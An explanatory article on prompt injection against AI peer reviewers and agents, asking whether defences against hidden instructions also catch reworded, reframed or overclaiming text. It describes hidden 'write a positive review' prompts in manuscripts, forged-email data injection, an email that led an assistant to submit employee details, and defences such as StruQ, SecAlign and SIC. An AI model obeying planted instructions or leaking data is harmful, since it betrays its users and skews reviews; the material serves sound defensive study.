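# Whether defences against injected instructions also protect against subtle changes of meaning and framing

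## Prompt injection and AI reviewers: the background

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), the type of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker puts text into something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a PDF, to make the model do what the attacker wants instead of what its user or operator asked. The most familiar form is a command to ignore the model's instructions and do something else, and most defences target such commands. But text can also sway a model without a command, for instance by describing a weak result in flattering terms or claiming more than the evidence supports. Whether the same defences help against this is a separate question. Researchers have studied it most directly in scientific peer review, where authors have an obvious motive to sway reviewers and LLMs now read many papers.

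### How a document comes to act as a command

Three parties supply the text that an LLM works from. The operator, meaning the company or conference that runs the system, writes standing instructions known as the system prompt. The user types a request. The software then adds whatever outside material the request involves, for example the text of a paper. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, write the whole process in two lines:

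X = s ‖ q ‖ T

y = M(X)

Here s is the system prompt, q is the user's request, T is the text that a parser extracted from the document, and ‖ means joining end to end. The model M computes its output y only from the joined text X. Developers train these models to follow instructions, and an imperative sentence inside T is still an instruction.

Real products put markers between the parts of a prompt, and developers try to teach models to treat the parts differently. But the markers are only text. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, notes that injected commands work better when the attacker wraps them in imitations of those markers. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, trace the weakness to the transformer, the network design underlying today's LLMs, because it cannot reliably distinguish between the operator's instructions,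 the user's query and retrieved data.

An attacker can inject hostile text directly, by typing it into the prompt, or indirectly, by planting it in outside material that someone else's model later reads. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* that only indirect injection matters much in peer review, because authors can't control what reviewers type. By Lin's account, indirect injection became prominent in March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan used hidden text on a web page to make Microsoft's Bing chatbot produce false information. Job applicants soon tried white-on-white text in their résumés.

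Two kinds of system recur in the research. An AI reviewer is an LLM that reads a scientific paper and writes a review, usually with scores. An AI agent is an LLM that can act through tools, for example by browsing the web, querying a database or calling other software. An attack is easier to notice when the output is an action than when it is a judgement. If an agent sends a user's files to a stranger, it has clearly gone wrong, and a log will show it. If an AI reviewer gives a manipulated paper 6 out of 10, the score looks normal, and the effect of the attack shows only when that score is compared with the one for the unaltered paper.

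### The hidden prompts of 2025

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions to LLMs in manuscripts on arXiv, the public server where many computer scientists post their papers. Lin searched for telltale phrases and found 18 such papers. The instructions were in white or microscopic type, which human readers miss but PDF parsers extract like any other text. Ten papers had only an instruction to write a positive review, three had only an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two had both. The other three included an outline of the desired review, with strengths to emphasise and trivial weaknesses to mention. There may be more than 18 such papers, since an author could hide a prompt in a confidential conference submission and delete it before posting the paper publicly.

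One author planned to withdraw the manuscript. Another defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use LLMs against the rules. Lin reasonably doubts this, because a trap needs only an odd, neutral instruction, and every one of these injected instructions favoured the author.

The prompts may not have helped their authors. Collu and colleagues added one of them to two rejected papers and asked GPT-4o for five reviews of each version. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and the reviews still listed weaknesses. (Both ratings were already high without the prompt, which left little room to rise.) Zhu and colleagues similarly found that general instructions to be positive had minor effects on GPT-5-mini's reviews, but instructions aimed at a specific field of the review form changed the ratings and the listed weaknesses.

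Better evidence that hidden commands can work comes from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which banned some of its reviewers from using LLMs at all. The organisers hid an instruction in each PDF telling any LLM to include two particular phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. In tests shortly before the January submission deadline, most leading models complied more than 80% of the time (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The organisers caught 795 reviews this way and rejected 497 papers submitted by the reviewers responsible.

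Conferences have written rules against prompt injection by authors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that two large AI conferences, CVPR and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), class hidden prompts as collusion in the rules they issued in 2025 for their 2026 meetings. ICML can sanction all of an author's submissions, and those of coauthors. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) lists prompt injection as an ethics violation in the call for its 2027 conference, with penalties ranging from rejection of the paper to a ban of several years.

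### How much reviewing LLMs now do

The largest official use so far was at AAAI's 2026 conference, where each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced the reviews in under a day at less than a dollar per paper. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer. In the follow-up survey, 53.9% of respondents judged the AI reviews useful, and 13.8% of the reviewers and senior committee members who answered said that one had changed their evaluation of a paper. AAAI is continuing the pilot for 2027, but reviewers will see the AI review only after they submit their own, which should limit this influence.

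Unofficial use is much wider. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran its classifier on the public reviews for ICLR 2026. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, counted 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram has a commercial interest in such numbers, but its classifier labelled none of the reviews it checked from 2022, before ChatGPT had spread, as fully AI-generated. Emi also found that scores rose with the degree of AI involvement in a review, which suggests that some reviewers were letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose any LLM use and holds them responsible for the output.

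The newest figures come from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,486 participants after ICML 2026. Among the respondents who reviewed under the ban, 22.5% admitted to using an LLM anyway. Pangram's classifier, applied to a sample of reviews, rated only 52.2% of those written under the ban as human-written, against 37.0% where the conference allowed limited use. The hidden phrases had appeared in about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, so that check caught only the most careless cases. Kim and colleagues also assigned some papers to the two policies at random and found almost identical average scores, 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. They planted no manipulated papers, so the trial doesn't show how one would have fared.

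Bans on reviewers using AI are common but far from universal. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) found that 13 of 63 AI conferences prohibited it as of May 2026, 32 allowed it in part and 17 had no policy. Of 48 leading medical journals, 28 prohibited it.

### One paper, two copies

Suppose a team has written a paper on a new method for forecasting river floods. The method is slightly better than the old one, and the team tested it on two rivers. An AI reviewer gives the paper 4 out of 10.

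The team now makes two altered copies. The first has an added line of white text instructing any LLM to praise the work and recommend acceptance. The second has a reworded abstract, in which the danger of floods comes first, the improvement sounds decisive, and the two rivers appear near the end as "diverse real-world conditions". It contains no hidden text or instructions. The experiments are the same in both copies. Suppose each copy now scores 6.

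A filter can search for the string in the first copy, and a conference can punish its use. The change in the second copy looks like normal editing, and AAAI's call expressly allows authors to use generative AI judiciously when preparing a manuscript. The second copy's change is a semantic perturbation, which alters wording, framing or claims in the author's favour without giving the model an instruction. If a defence brings the first copy back down to 4, does it do the same for the second?

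Xin, Weng and colleagues trained an AI reviewer to withstand hidden prompts (*SafeReview*, April 2026). They write in the limitations section that they tested it only against instruction-style injections, and that their results could not establish its robustness to "more subtle, non-instruction-based semantic perturbations". This gap matters in practice because Li and colleagues have shown that rewording an abstract can raise the scores given by AI reviewers without such training.

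### How studies measure an attack

The simplest measure is the score shift, the score after the attack minus the score of the untouched text:

Δs = s_adv − s_orig

The shift in score is +2 for both copies of the flood paper. Xin and colleagues inserted hidden instructions into 100 papers and found that the average score from five AI reviewers rose by 1.61, from 5.72 to 7.33. The increase was 4.26 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking but only 0.31 for DeepReviewer-14B, a model built for reviewing. An LLM can also score the same paper differently each time, so a shift is hard to interpret unless the researchers average several reviews of each version.

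Attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet some criterion of success, so it means little unless the criterion is stated. Li and colleagues collect eight reviews of a paper before rewording it and eight after. They count a success if the mean score rises and a one-sided statistical test puts the probability of so large a difference arising by chance below 5%. They also report a looser version that requires only a higher mean. An unchanged paper would meet the looser criterion nearly half the time, because the second batch of reviews is as likely to have a higher mean as a lower one, and ties are rare. For the best of three rewordings, the success rate is above 60% on the loose criterion and about 38% on the strict one.

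Conferences ultimately accept or reject, so some studies convert scores into decisions and count the errors. The false positive rate is the share of papers deserving rejection that the AI reviewer would accept. The false negative rate is the share of papers deserving acceptance that it would reject. What a paper "deserves" here is the decision that human reviewers reached. When Xin and colleagues turned their strongest attacker on DeepReviewer-14B, the false positive rate went from 30.1% to 56.4%, while the false negative rate fell from 45.9% to 14.7%. An attack that pushes every score upward rescues good papers along with bad ones. Overall accuracy therefore moved only from 63.7% to 59.4%, and a reader who looked at accuracy alone would have missed most of the damage. (In work on filters the same terms have another meaning: a false positive there is a clean document that the filter wrongly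 flags.)

Rank correlation ignores the level of the scores and compares the order in which two judges place the papers. The usual version is Spearman's ρ, which runs from −1 for exactly reversed orders, through 0 for no relation, to 1 for identical ones. With n papers and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a paper's two ranks. Fichtl and colleagues give an example of why the order needs its own measure. GPT-5 scored 50 ICLR papers far above the human reviewers, 6.8 on average against 4.3, yet its ranking agreed moderately well with theirs, at ρ = 0.60. Meta's Llama 4 was more generous still, at 7.9, and its ranking bore no relation to the human one.

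An attack lowers ρ if it raises some papers' scores more than others', whereas adding one point to every score would leave ρ unchanged. Xin and colleagues observed such a drop in a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they attacked all 300 papers, ρ fell from 0.357 to 0.090. Even 0.357 is low, partly because human reviewers often disagree with each other. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, in which two committees judged the same submissions independently. One committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers that the other accepted.

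## What separates an instruction from a semantic perturbation

An instruction differs from a semantic perturbation in what the model takes the text to be. You can't tell them apart by their effect on the score, because the two altered copies of the flood paper get the same score. You can't tell them apart by visibility either, since an author could print a command to the AI reviewer in ordinary black type, and a job applicant could hide an invented qualification in white text. Research on AI agents gives the most exact account of the difference.

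### Instructions, trusted data and untrusted data

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, split everything an agent reads into an instruction I and data D, and then split the data into a trusted part D_T and an untrusted part D_U. The instruction is the system prompt plus the user's request. Trusted data is what the agent or its tools generate themselves, such as the sender's address that a mail service attaches to an email. Untrusted data is what outsiders can write, such as the body of the email. An attacker can plant text only in the untrusted part. If D_A is the planted text, an instruction injection succeeds when

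LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

The left side represents the real situation, where the planted text is in the untrusted data. The right side represents a hypothetical one, where the same text is in the instructions. The sign ≈ means that the model produces almost the same output in both, so it responds as if its operator or user had written the attacker's text.

Choi and colleagues contrast this with an attack of their own, agent data injection, in which the model takes the planted text for trusted data:

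LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

Suppose an attacker sends an email whose body imitates the mailbox layout so that it seems to contain a second email, from one of the user's colleagues. The mail service has recorded one email, but the model interprets punctuation and layout loosely, so it processes the text as two and accepts the fake one because of the apparent sender. In a data injection like this, the agent carries on with the user's task but works from facts that the attacker chose, whereas an instruction injection makes it drop the user's task and do the attacker's. Most of the defences that Choi and colleagues tested against commands did not reliably stop data injection.

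A reworded abstract fits neither equation. The abstract is untrusted data because the paper's authors wrote it, and the AI reviewer correctly treats it as their description of their own work, but gives it too much weight. A model that never mixed up I, D_T and D_U could therefore still raise the flood paper's score from 4 to 6. There is also no D_A, which is what an attacker adds to honest material. Here the authors write the whole paper, and the reworded sentence replaces another.

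Invented facts can work the same way. Choi and colleagues mention a study by Zhang and colleagues, who hid made-up experience in résumés to sway an LLM that screens applicants. The LLM processed the hidden text only as untrusted data.

The equations only make sense together with the prose around them. A sentence thanking a colleague would leave a review unchanged whether it appeared in the paper or in the system prompt, so it satisfies both equations without injecting anything. The equations omit the condition that the model must mistakenly treat D_A as an instruction or as trusted data, and that its output must change as a result.

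### Holding merit equal

Li and colleagues approach the problem from the other end and define an attack by its effect on two judges. One judge is V, the consensus of expert and responsible human reviewers, which gives a manuscript x its merit score V(x). The other is the AI reviewer f_θ, where θ stands for the model's parameters. Its score f_θ(x) should approximate V(x). Starting from a draft x_ori, the author looks for

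x_adv = argmax f_θ(x′), with x′ in C_inv ∩ C_fl

Here x′ is any candidate version, and "argmax" picks the candidate with the highest AI score. Candidates must belong to two sets at once. C_inv contains the versions that human experts would consider about as good as the original:

C_inv = { x′ : |V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε }

The tolerance ε allows for the ordinary noise in human reviewing. C_fl contains the versions that read like normal scientific prose:

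C_fl = { x′ : exp( −(1/|x′|) Σ log P_sci(x′_t | x′_<t) ) ≤ λ }

P_sci is a language model of scientific text, |x′| is the length of x′ in tokens (the word fragments that models process), and P_sci(x′_t | x′_<t) is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The whole expression is the perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, and λ is the highest perplexity allowed.

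The weakness that the attacker exploits is what Li and colleagues call a sensitivity mismatch. For some x′ in both sets,

f_θ(x′) ≫ f_θ(x), while V(x′) ≈ V(x)

In the flood example, experts who read both versions might give each a 4, while the AI reviewer gives one a 4 and the other a 6. The AI reviewer lacks the invariance that an evaluator should have.

This definition has the advantage of not depending on how much the wording or even the meaning changed. Li and colleagues assume that some versions in C_inv differ in content but have equal merit. But V is an idealisation that nobody can compute for every candidate, so in their experiments they approximate it by editing only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text. This is a good safeguard against changing the soundness of the work, but a weaker one for presentation, which the ICLR review form also scores and a better abstract can improve.

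Human reviewers disagree a lot, so if ε were wide enough to cover all their noise, a rewrite that deserved an extra point might count as neutral. One way around this is to subtract any change in human scores from the change in AI scores. If experts would raise the rewritten flood paper's score by 0.5 and the AI reviewer raises it by 2, the remaining 1.5 points need explaining.

A hidden prompt can satisfy these formulas. Human reviewers who see only the printed page won't notice white text, so V doesn't change. The perplexity limit does little to exclude the prompt, because perplexity is averaged over the whole paper. If an instruction adds 20 tokens to a paper of 8,000, and each is 30 times less probable than the paper's typical token, perplexity rises by less than 1%. Li and colleagues describe the attack as rephrasing, which excludes hidden prompts, but their formulas don't exclude them.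 A definition of semantic perturbation therefore needs a separate condition that the text contains no instruction.

The mismatch shows only that an author can change a paper's phrasing without changing its merit. Li and colleagues also infer that the AI reviewer prioritises stylistic features that don't correlate with merit, which the mismatch doesn't establish. Careful phrasing may well be more common in careful papers, which would explain why a model learned to reward it.

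### Holding the evidence fixed

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, avoid the need to estimate V by restricting what the attacker may edit. They divide a paper into three zones:

- The free zone is the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. The attacker may rewrite these but may not add scientific claims that the original paper doesn't support.
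- The limited zone is the description of methods and the analysis of results. The attacker may rephrase or reorganise it but must keep the facts.
- The fixed zone is the data, tables, figures, equations, proofs and numerical results, which the attacker may not touch.

If S is the paper's source file and C(S) is the set of all revisions that respect these limits, the attacker solves

max J( Y(D, T), Y(D′, T) ), over S′ in C(S)

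D and D′ are the PDFs made from the original source S and the revised source S′. Y is the combined outcome of several AI reviews under a review form T, and J measures how much more favourable the reviews became, counting both scores and written comments.

Anyone who has both source files can check the fixed zone by comparing them, which is much more practical than relying on a hypothetical panel of experts. The free zone is harder to check because somebody has to decide whether the original paper supports a claim. For example, "diverse real-world conditions" might be a fair description of two rivers if one is a mountain stream and the other a slow lowland river.

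Yang and colleagues tested their limits with an audit in which three people compared 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which. They rated five aspects of each pair from 0 (materially different) to 2 (preserved), with 1 meaning "partially different or unclear". Experimental setup averaged 1.93 and method 1.87, but the conclusions and main claims averaged only 0.97. Twenty of the 30 pairs reached 80% of the maximum score, the threshold for counting a pair as preserved. Yang and colleagues take this as consistent with unchanged scientific content. The ratings support that reading for the setup and method, but not for the conclusions and main claims, which many of the revisions probably changed along with the presentation.

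Their detailed example also fits the zones poorly. The attack restated a known bound as a formal proposition, although equations and proofs belong to the fixed zone. It also added an analysis of computational complexity, which the AI reviewer had criticised the paper for lacking. The AI reviewer then dropped that criticism, and was arguably right to do so.

### What the older work on synonyms learned

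Researchers had faced the same difficulty years earlier with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model make a mistake. Changes to an image can be too faint to see, but any change of wording is visible, so researchers working on text required the meaning to stay the same instead.

The best-known attack of this type is TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. For a classifier F and a text X, an adversarial example X_adv has to satisfy

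F(X_adv) ≠ F(X), and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

where Sim is a measure of similarity and ε is now the least similarity allowed. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to see which ones the classifier relies on most. It then replaces those words with near-synonyms of the same part of speech, discards replacements that change the sentence too much by an automatic measure, and stops once the classifier changes its answer. On film reviews it cut the accuracy of BERT, a leading language model of the time, from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing about 6% of the words. Jin and colleagues also required that human readers should still classify the text as before, which is close to Li and colleagues' condition on V.

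The automatic measure was a poor guide to meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, below the paper's threshold of 4. In one case TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which was arguably reasonable given the new wording. When Morris and colleagues tightened the limits to match human judgement and added a grammar check, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

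Much of the apparent weakness therefore came from changes that weren't neutral. The same doubt applies to current work. Li and colleagues use the same language model to write their meaning-preserving rewrites and to check that they are equivalent, and the audit by Yang and colleagues shows how much claims can change under rules meant to prevent it.

Morris and colleagues also pointed out that two texts with the same meaning can have different correct answers. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Peer review is partly like this, because reviewers are supposed to reward clarity. Li and colleagues therefore had good reason to use equal merit instead of similar wording as their criterion.

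### "Semantic manipulation" of AI agents

*AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a broader category. It classifies hostile online content by the part of an agent that the content targets. One of its six classes, semantic manipulation, targets reasoning and works "without issuing overt commands". In the simplest example, a page calls a product "the industry-standard solution" and uses enough similar language to bias an agent's summary. This is close to the reworded abstract.

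The class doesn't match semantic perturbation exactly. It also includes malicious instructions presented as security exercises or educational material, which are still instructions. It leaves out most planted false statements, because Franklin and colleagues treat poisoning an agent's knowledge base as an attack on memory. Sorting attacks by target makes sense for someone securing each part of an agent, but it is less useful for deciding whether a defence against commands will work, because that depends on whether the attack contains a command.

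Some of their evidence on framing also concerns ordinary bias. They cite findings that models use information in the middle of a long text less well, and judge the same story differently under a different author's name. Both effects occur without an attacker, though an attacker could exploit them.

### Five kinds of text that give no command

The table below separates the kinds by four questions, with examples from the flood paper. It includes instruction-style attacks for comparison.

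| Kind | Example | Does it direct the model? | Does it change the meaning? | Does it assert a falsehood? | Does it disguise its origin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-style attack | A line telling the AI reviewer to recommend acceptance | Yes | It adds a request | Not necessarily | Sometimes |
| Rewording | "We used two rivers" becomes "Two rivers served as test cases" | No | No | No | No |
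| Reframing | The paper presents its two rivers as a deliberate contrast | No | It changes the interpretation, not the evidence | No, but it may suggest one | No |
| Overclaiming | "The method is reliable on any river" | No | Yes | Often | No |
| False data | "We tested twelve rivers" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forged source | A fake editor's note reports a successful replication | No | Yes | Yes, at least about who wrote it | Yes |

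Strictly speaking, only rewording, reframing and overclaiming are semantic perturbations. False data and forged sources also contain no command, but they rely on invented facts. A forged source can be an instance of Choi and colleagues' data injection if the model mistakes it for part of the trusted record, whereas plain false data is not disguised in this way.

Actual attacks can fall into more than one of these rows. Of the three strategies Li and colleagues use, only rewording preserves meaning. Their second, rewriting, composes a new abstract from a summary of the paper, which leaves room for reframing. They describe the third as overclaiming, but they prompt the language model to avoid exaggeration and keep claims proportionate to the evidence. Many of the outputs are therefore probably closer to reframing, and the results may understate the effect of real exaggeration. The revisions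 by Yang and colleagues are mainly reframing but, judging by the audit, include some overclaiming.

### Three hard cases

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside security researchers had used against ChatGPT. The email reads like a routine message about a company restructuring, but its action items say that the recipient's AI assistant is authorised to process employee records and should submit a name and address to a validation system. The attack worked in half of the tests when the user had asked for thorough research on the day's emails.

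This is an instruction-style attack, despite its polite tone. "The assistant should submit these details" is as much an instruction as an imperative would be, and the claim of authority adds false data to support it. Suppose the email instead contained only the claim that the company validates every new employee's details through a certain portal. That claim doesn't direct the assistant to do anything, but the assistant might still infer that sending the details was the next step in its task, and send them. The email would then cause the same harm through false data alone. OpenAI concedes that detecting such a fully developed attack at the input becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

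A paper's claims about its own merit are harder to classify as instructions or semantic perturbations. An abstract could progress from "We make three contributions" to "The contributions are significant," "The paper meets every criterion for acceptance," "The paper deserves acceptance," and finally "Accept the paper." The first sentence is normal academic prose and the last is a command, but each step between them is small. The sentence about meeting every criterion gives no order, but it also contains no information about the paper's subject. It only supplies a verdict for the AI reviewer to copy.

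This sentence is worded as an overclaim, since no paper can establish that it meets every criterion. It might still act like an injection if the model treats it as a finding by the conference. An experimenter could test this by putting "The authors state that" in front of it. If the score stays high, the model is giving weight to an open boast. If the score gain disappears, the model had probably misattributed the sentence. The classification therefore depends partly on how a particular model responds, and the same sentence could be an injection for one model and a boast for another.

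Honest good writing is the hardest case because it can't be classified from the text alone. Suppose the flood team's first abstract was muddled and a colleague fixed it. If experts would now score the paper higher by more than ε, the new version falls outside C_inv and Li and colleagues' definition doesn't count it as an attack. If experts would barely notice but the AI reviewer adds two points, the new version falls inside C_inv and counts as an attack, although nobody did anything wrong. One strategy Yang and colleagues list is toning down exaggerated claims, which every reviewer should welcome. They say that whether an edit clarifies or manipulates depends on whether the framing matches the underlying science.

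The separate scores on a review form help somewhat in judging whether an AI reviewer was right to respond to a reworded abstract. A clearer abstract can fairly earn a higher score for presentation. A higher score for soundness needs a better reason, such as evidence that the old abstract had made hard to find. If that evidence was already easy to find, the AI reviewer has treated clearer writing as a sign of sounder research.

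### Whether intent belongs in the definition

Franklin and colleagues include intent in their definition of a trap, which is content "engineered specifically to misdirect or exploit" an agent. This is sensible for law and punishment. The Google DeepMind researchers want future regulation to distinguish passive adversarial examples from traps built as deliberate attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*. A conference likewise has reason to treat an author who searched for a phrase that fools its AI reviewer differently from one who hired an editor.

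Measures of robustness should not depend on intent. One team could write an abstract by running an optimiser against an AI reviewer, and another could arrive at the same abstract by taking a colleague's advice. A model given only the abstract has no basis for scoring them differently. Optimisation and ordinary revision are also becoming harder to distinguish. Li and colleagues note that ICML 2026 offered authors AI feedback on their papers before the deadline. An author who keeps revising until such a tool returns no more criticisms is carrying out a slow version of Li and colleagues' attack, perhaps without meaning to game the review.

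A semantic perturbation can be defined without reference to motive, as a change to a text that adds no instruction but shifts the output in favour of the text's author by more than any change in merit justifies. The word "attack" can then be reserved for deliberate cases.

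## How defences against injected instructions work

Developers can defend against injected instructions by scanning outside text before the model reads it, marking the text as untrusted in the prompt, training the model to disregard commands in it, or deleting the commands. These methods all assume that the attack contains an instruction. A subtle change of meaning or framing need not contain one, so it can get past these defences even when they work as designed.

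### Classifiers

A classifier is a small model that reads outside text and returns a probability that the text contains an injection. Several studies test Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a classifier with 86 million parameters. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* that its scores mostly fall below 0.2 or above 0.8, and they treat any score over 0.5 as an attack.

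Developers train such classifiers on texts labelled clean or injected, so what they detect depends on which texts count as injected. The reworded copy of the flood paper contains only the authors' description of their work, so it is clean under the usual labelling rule. Even a classifier that applied this rule without error would let it through.

A newer detector makes this dependence explicit. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, look inside the model that is processing the text. Each layer of an LLM represents the text as a long list of numbers. Chen and colleagues collect these lists for many instructions and for many passages of ordinary information, then compute the direction that best separates the two groups:

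w ∝ Σ_I⁻¹ (μ_I − μ_K)

Here μ_I is the average for instructions, μ_K is the average for information (K stands for knowledge), and Σ_I describes how instructions differ from one another. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ_I gives less weight to differences in phrasing, such as "Summarize" against "TL;DR", and leaves what the paper calls "imperative intent". The detector measures how far a new text lies along w at several layers and flags the text if the measurements exceed their thresholds at enough of them.

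Requiring agreement between layers keeps false alarms rare. If each of 20 layers wrongly fires on 10% of harmless texts, and the layers err independently, the chance that at least half fire together is below 0.2%. Layers of the same network probably don't err independently, so the true rate should be higher, but Chen and colleagues still report false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary tasks. However, the detector measures how much a text resembles an instruction, and a flattering abstract probably resembles one no more than a sober abstract does, since both only give information.

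### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection uses the weakness of LLMs as a test. The defender asks a separate model to repeat a secret key, which is a random string, and to ignore the text that follows. Then comes the untrusted text. If it contains a command, the model may follow the command and fail to repeat the key. With g for the detection model, s_d for the request to repeat the key, k for the key and x for the text, the rule is:

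x is contaminated if k ∉ g(s_d ‖ x), and clean otherwise

An ordinary LLM is a mediocre detector because it sometimes repeats the key despite an injection and sometimes fails to repeat it on clean text. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore fine-tunes the detection model to be easier to hijack. Training alternates between two steps. The first optimises a string that joins the clean text to the injected command, so that the detection model still repeats the key while the application's own model follows the command. The second retrains the detection model to omit the key on those inputs and repeat it on clean ones. Across seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, the resulting detector almost never flagged clean text and missed at most 7% of injections from any existing attack tested.

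The test asks the model to repeat a key, and it detects an injected instruction if the model follows that instruction instead. A reworded abstract adds no competing instruction, so the model repeats the key and the test marks the abstract as clean.

Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction between prompt injections and adversarial examples. With an adversarial example, the model still performs its intended task but gets the answer wrong, and the attacker often needs no instruction. They report that their detector is less effective when the attacker's task is the same as the application's, because the attacker can then use an adversarial example instead of an instruction. In peer review the two tasks are nearly always the same, because the conference and the authors both want the paper scored, though the authors want a higher score.

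### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting leaves outside text intact and shows the model where it begins and ends. In the version Wang and colleagues tested, the software puts the text in special quotation marks and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside them. Sandwich prompting, a related method, repeats the user's request after the outside text, so the last instruction the model reads is the user's. Both methods require few resources and work with any model.

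An AI reviewer receives the whole paper between the marks. It can follow the rule against obeying anything in the paper and still base its score on the abstract, because its job is to judge the paper. Telling it to ignore the abstract's claims as well would leave it with much less to review.

### Training the model to ignore commands in data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection with older attacks on systems that carried commands and data over one channel. Early telephone switches treated a 2600 Hz tone on the voice line as a control signal, so callers could play that tone into the handset to get free calls. Similarly, text typed into a search box could become part of a database query. Engineers fixed both flaws by separating commands from data.

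StruQ tries to do the same for LLMs. A front end places the operator's prompt and the outside data in separate sections, divided by reserved tokens, and filters out anything in the data that could imitate those tokens. Chen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on ordinary examples and on examples with an extra instruction in the data section, which the correct response ignores. After this training, the model obeyed commands injected by hand-written attacks less than 2% of the time. An attack that uses the model's own gradients to optimise the injected text still succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97%.

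The comparison with databases also shows a limit of such protection. A database that separates commands from data won't run a customer's name as a query, but it will still store a false name.

StruQ trains the model only towards the right response. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) also trains it away from the wrong one. It takes an ordinary request, such as writing a function that checks whether a number is prime, and adds an unrelated question to the data, such as whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred response is the function, and the rejected response is an answer about dinosaurs. Both responses come from an existing dataset of instructions and answers, so nobody has to write or label anything by hand. The success rate of the strongest optimised attacks fell from 89% to 1% on one model and from 97% to 8% on another. An attack counted as successful if the response began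 with a particular word that the injected command told the model to print.

This method needs a response to an injected instruction, and a reworded abstract doesn't produce one. A review that scores the flood paper 4 and a review that scores it 6 both respond to the operator's instruction. To build a training pair, the researchers would need some other reason to prefer one review over the other.

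OpenAI's instruction hierarchy extends the idea from two levels to several. Instructions in the system prompt outrank those from the user, which outrank any in documents and tool results. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, describe the recipe that most such defences share:

1. Define the levels and their order.
2. Build a training set of inputs in which instructions at different levels conflict.
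3. Modify the model so that it receives a signal for the level of each token.
4. Train it to follow the higher level.

Earlier defences supply the instruction-hierarchy signal only at the model's input. Kariyappa and Suh supply it at every layer, which reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2. Both methods use the hierarchy to settle conflicts between instructions. Neither applies to an abstract that oversells its results, because the abstract conflicts with no instruction.

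Chang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Enemy*, train models to search for instructions as part of their reasoning. The model lists every instruction in its input, judges whether each one violates the system prompt, and only then responds. Across four models with seven or eight billion parameters, the method resisted an average of 92.5% of attempts to divert the model's behaviour and 98.0% of attempts to extract private information. A model that listed every instruction without error would still find none from the authors to judge in the reworded flood paper.

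### Removing commands before the model reads the text

*Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense* (Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter called SIC. It adds a harmless dummy command to the outside text and asks an LLM to replace all instructions with placeholders. If the dummy command survives, something in the text has probably interfered with the rewriting, and the agent halts. Otherwise, a second LLM call checks for remaining instructions, and the agent halts if any remain. If none do, SIC removes the placeholders and passes the text to the agent.

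With SIC, agents carried out the attacker's instruction in 0% of standard attacks on three parts of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for AI agents. SIC also interfered with ordinary work. When there was no attack, a GPT-4o agent completed 56% of its tasks with SIC, compared with 79% with an earlier version of Prompt Guard. Walter and colleagues trace most false alarms to harmless phrases that look like instructions, such as "Please note that". Scientific papers contain many such phrases ("let x be", "see the appendix", "consider the case"), so the problem might be worse in peer review.

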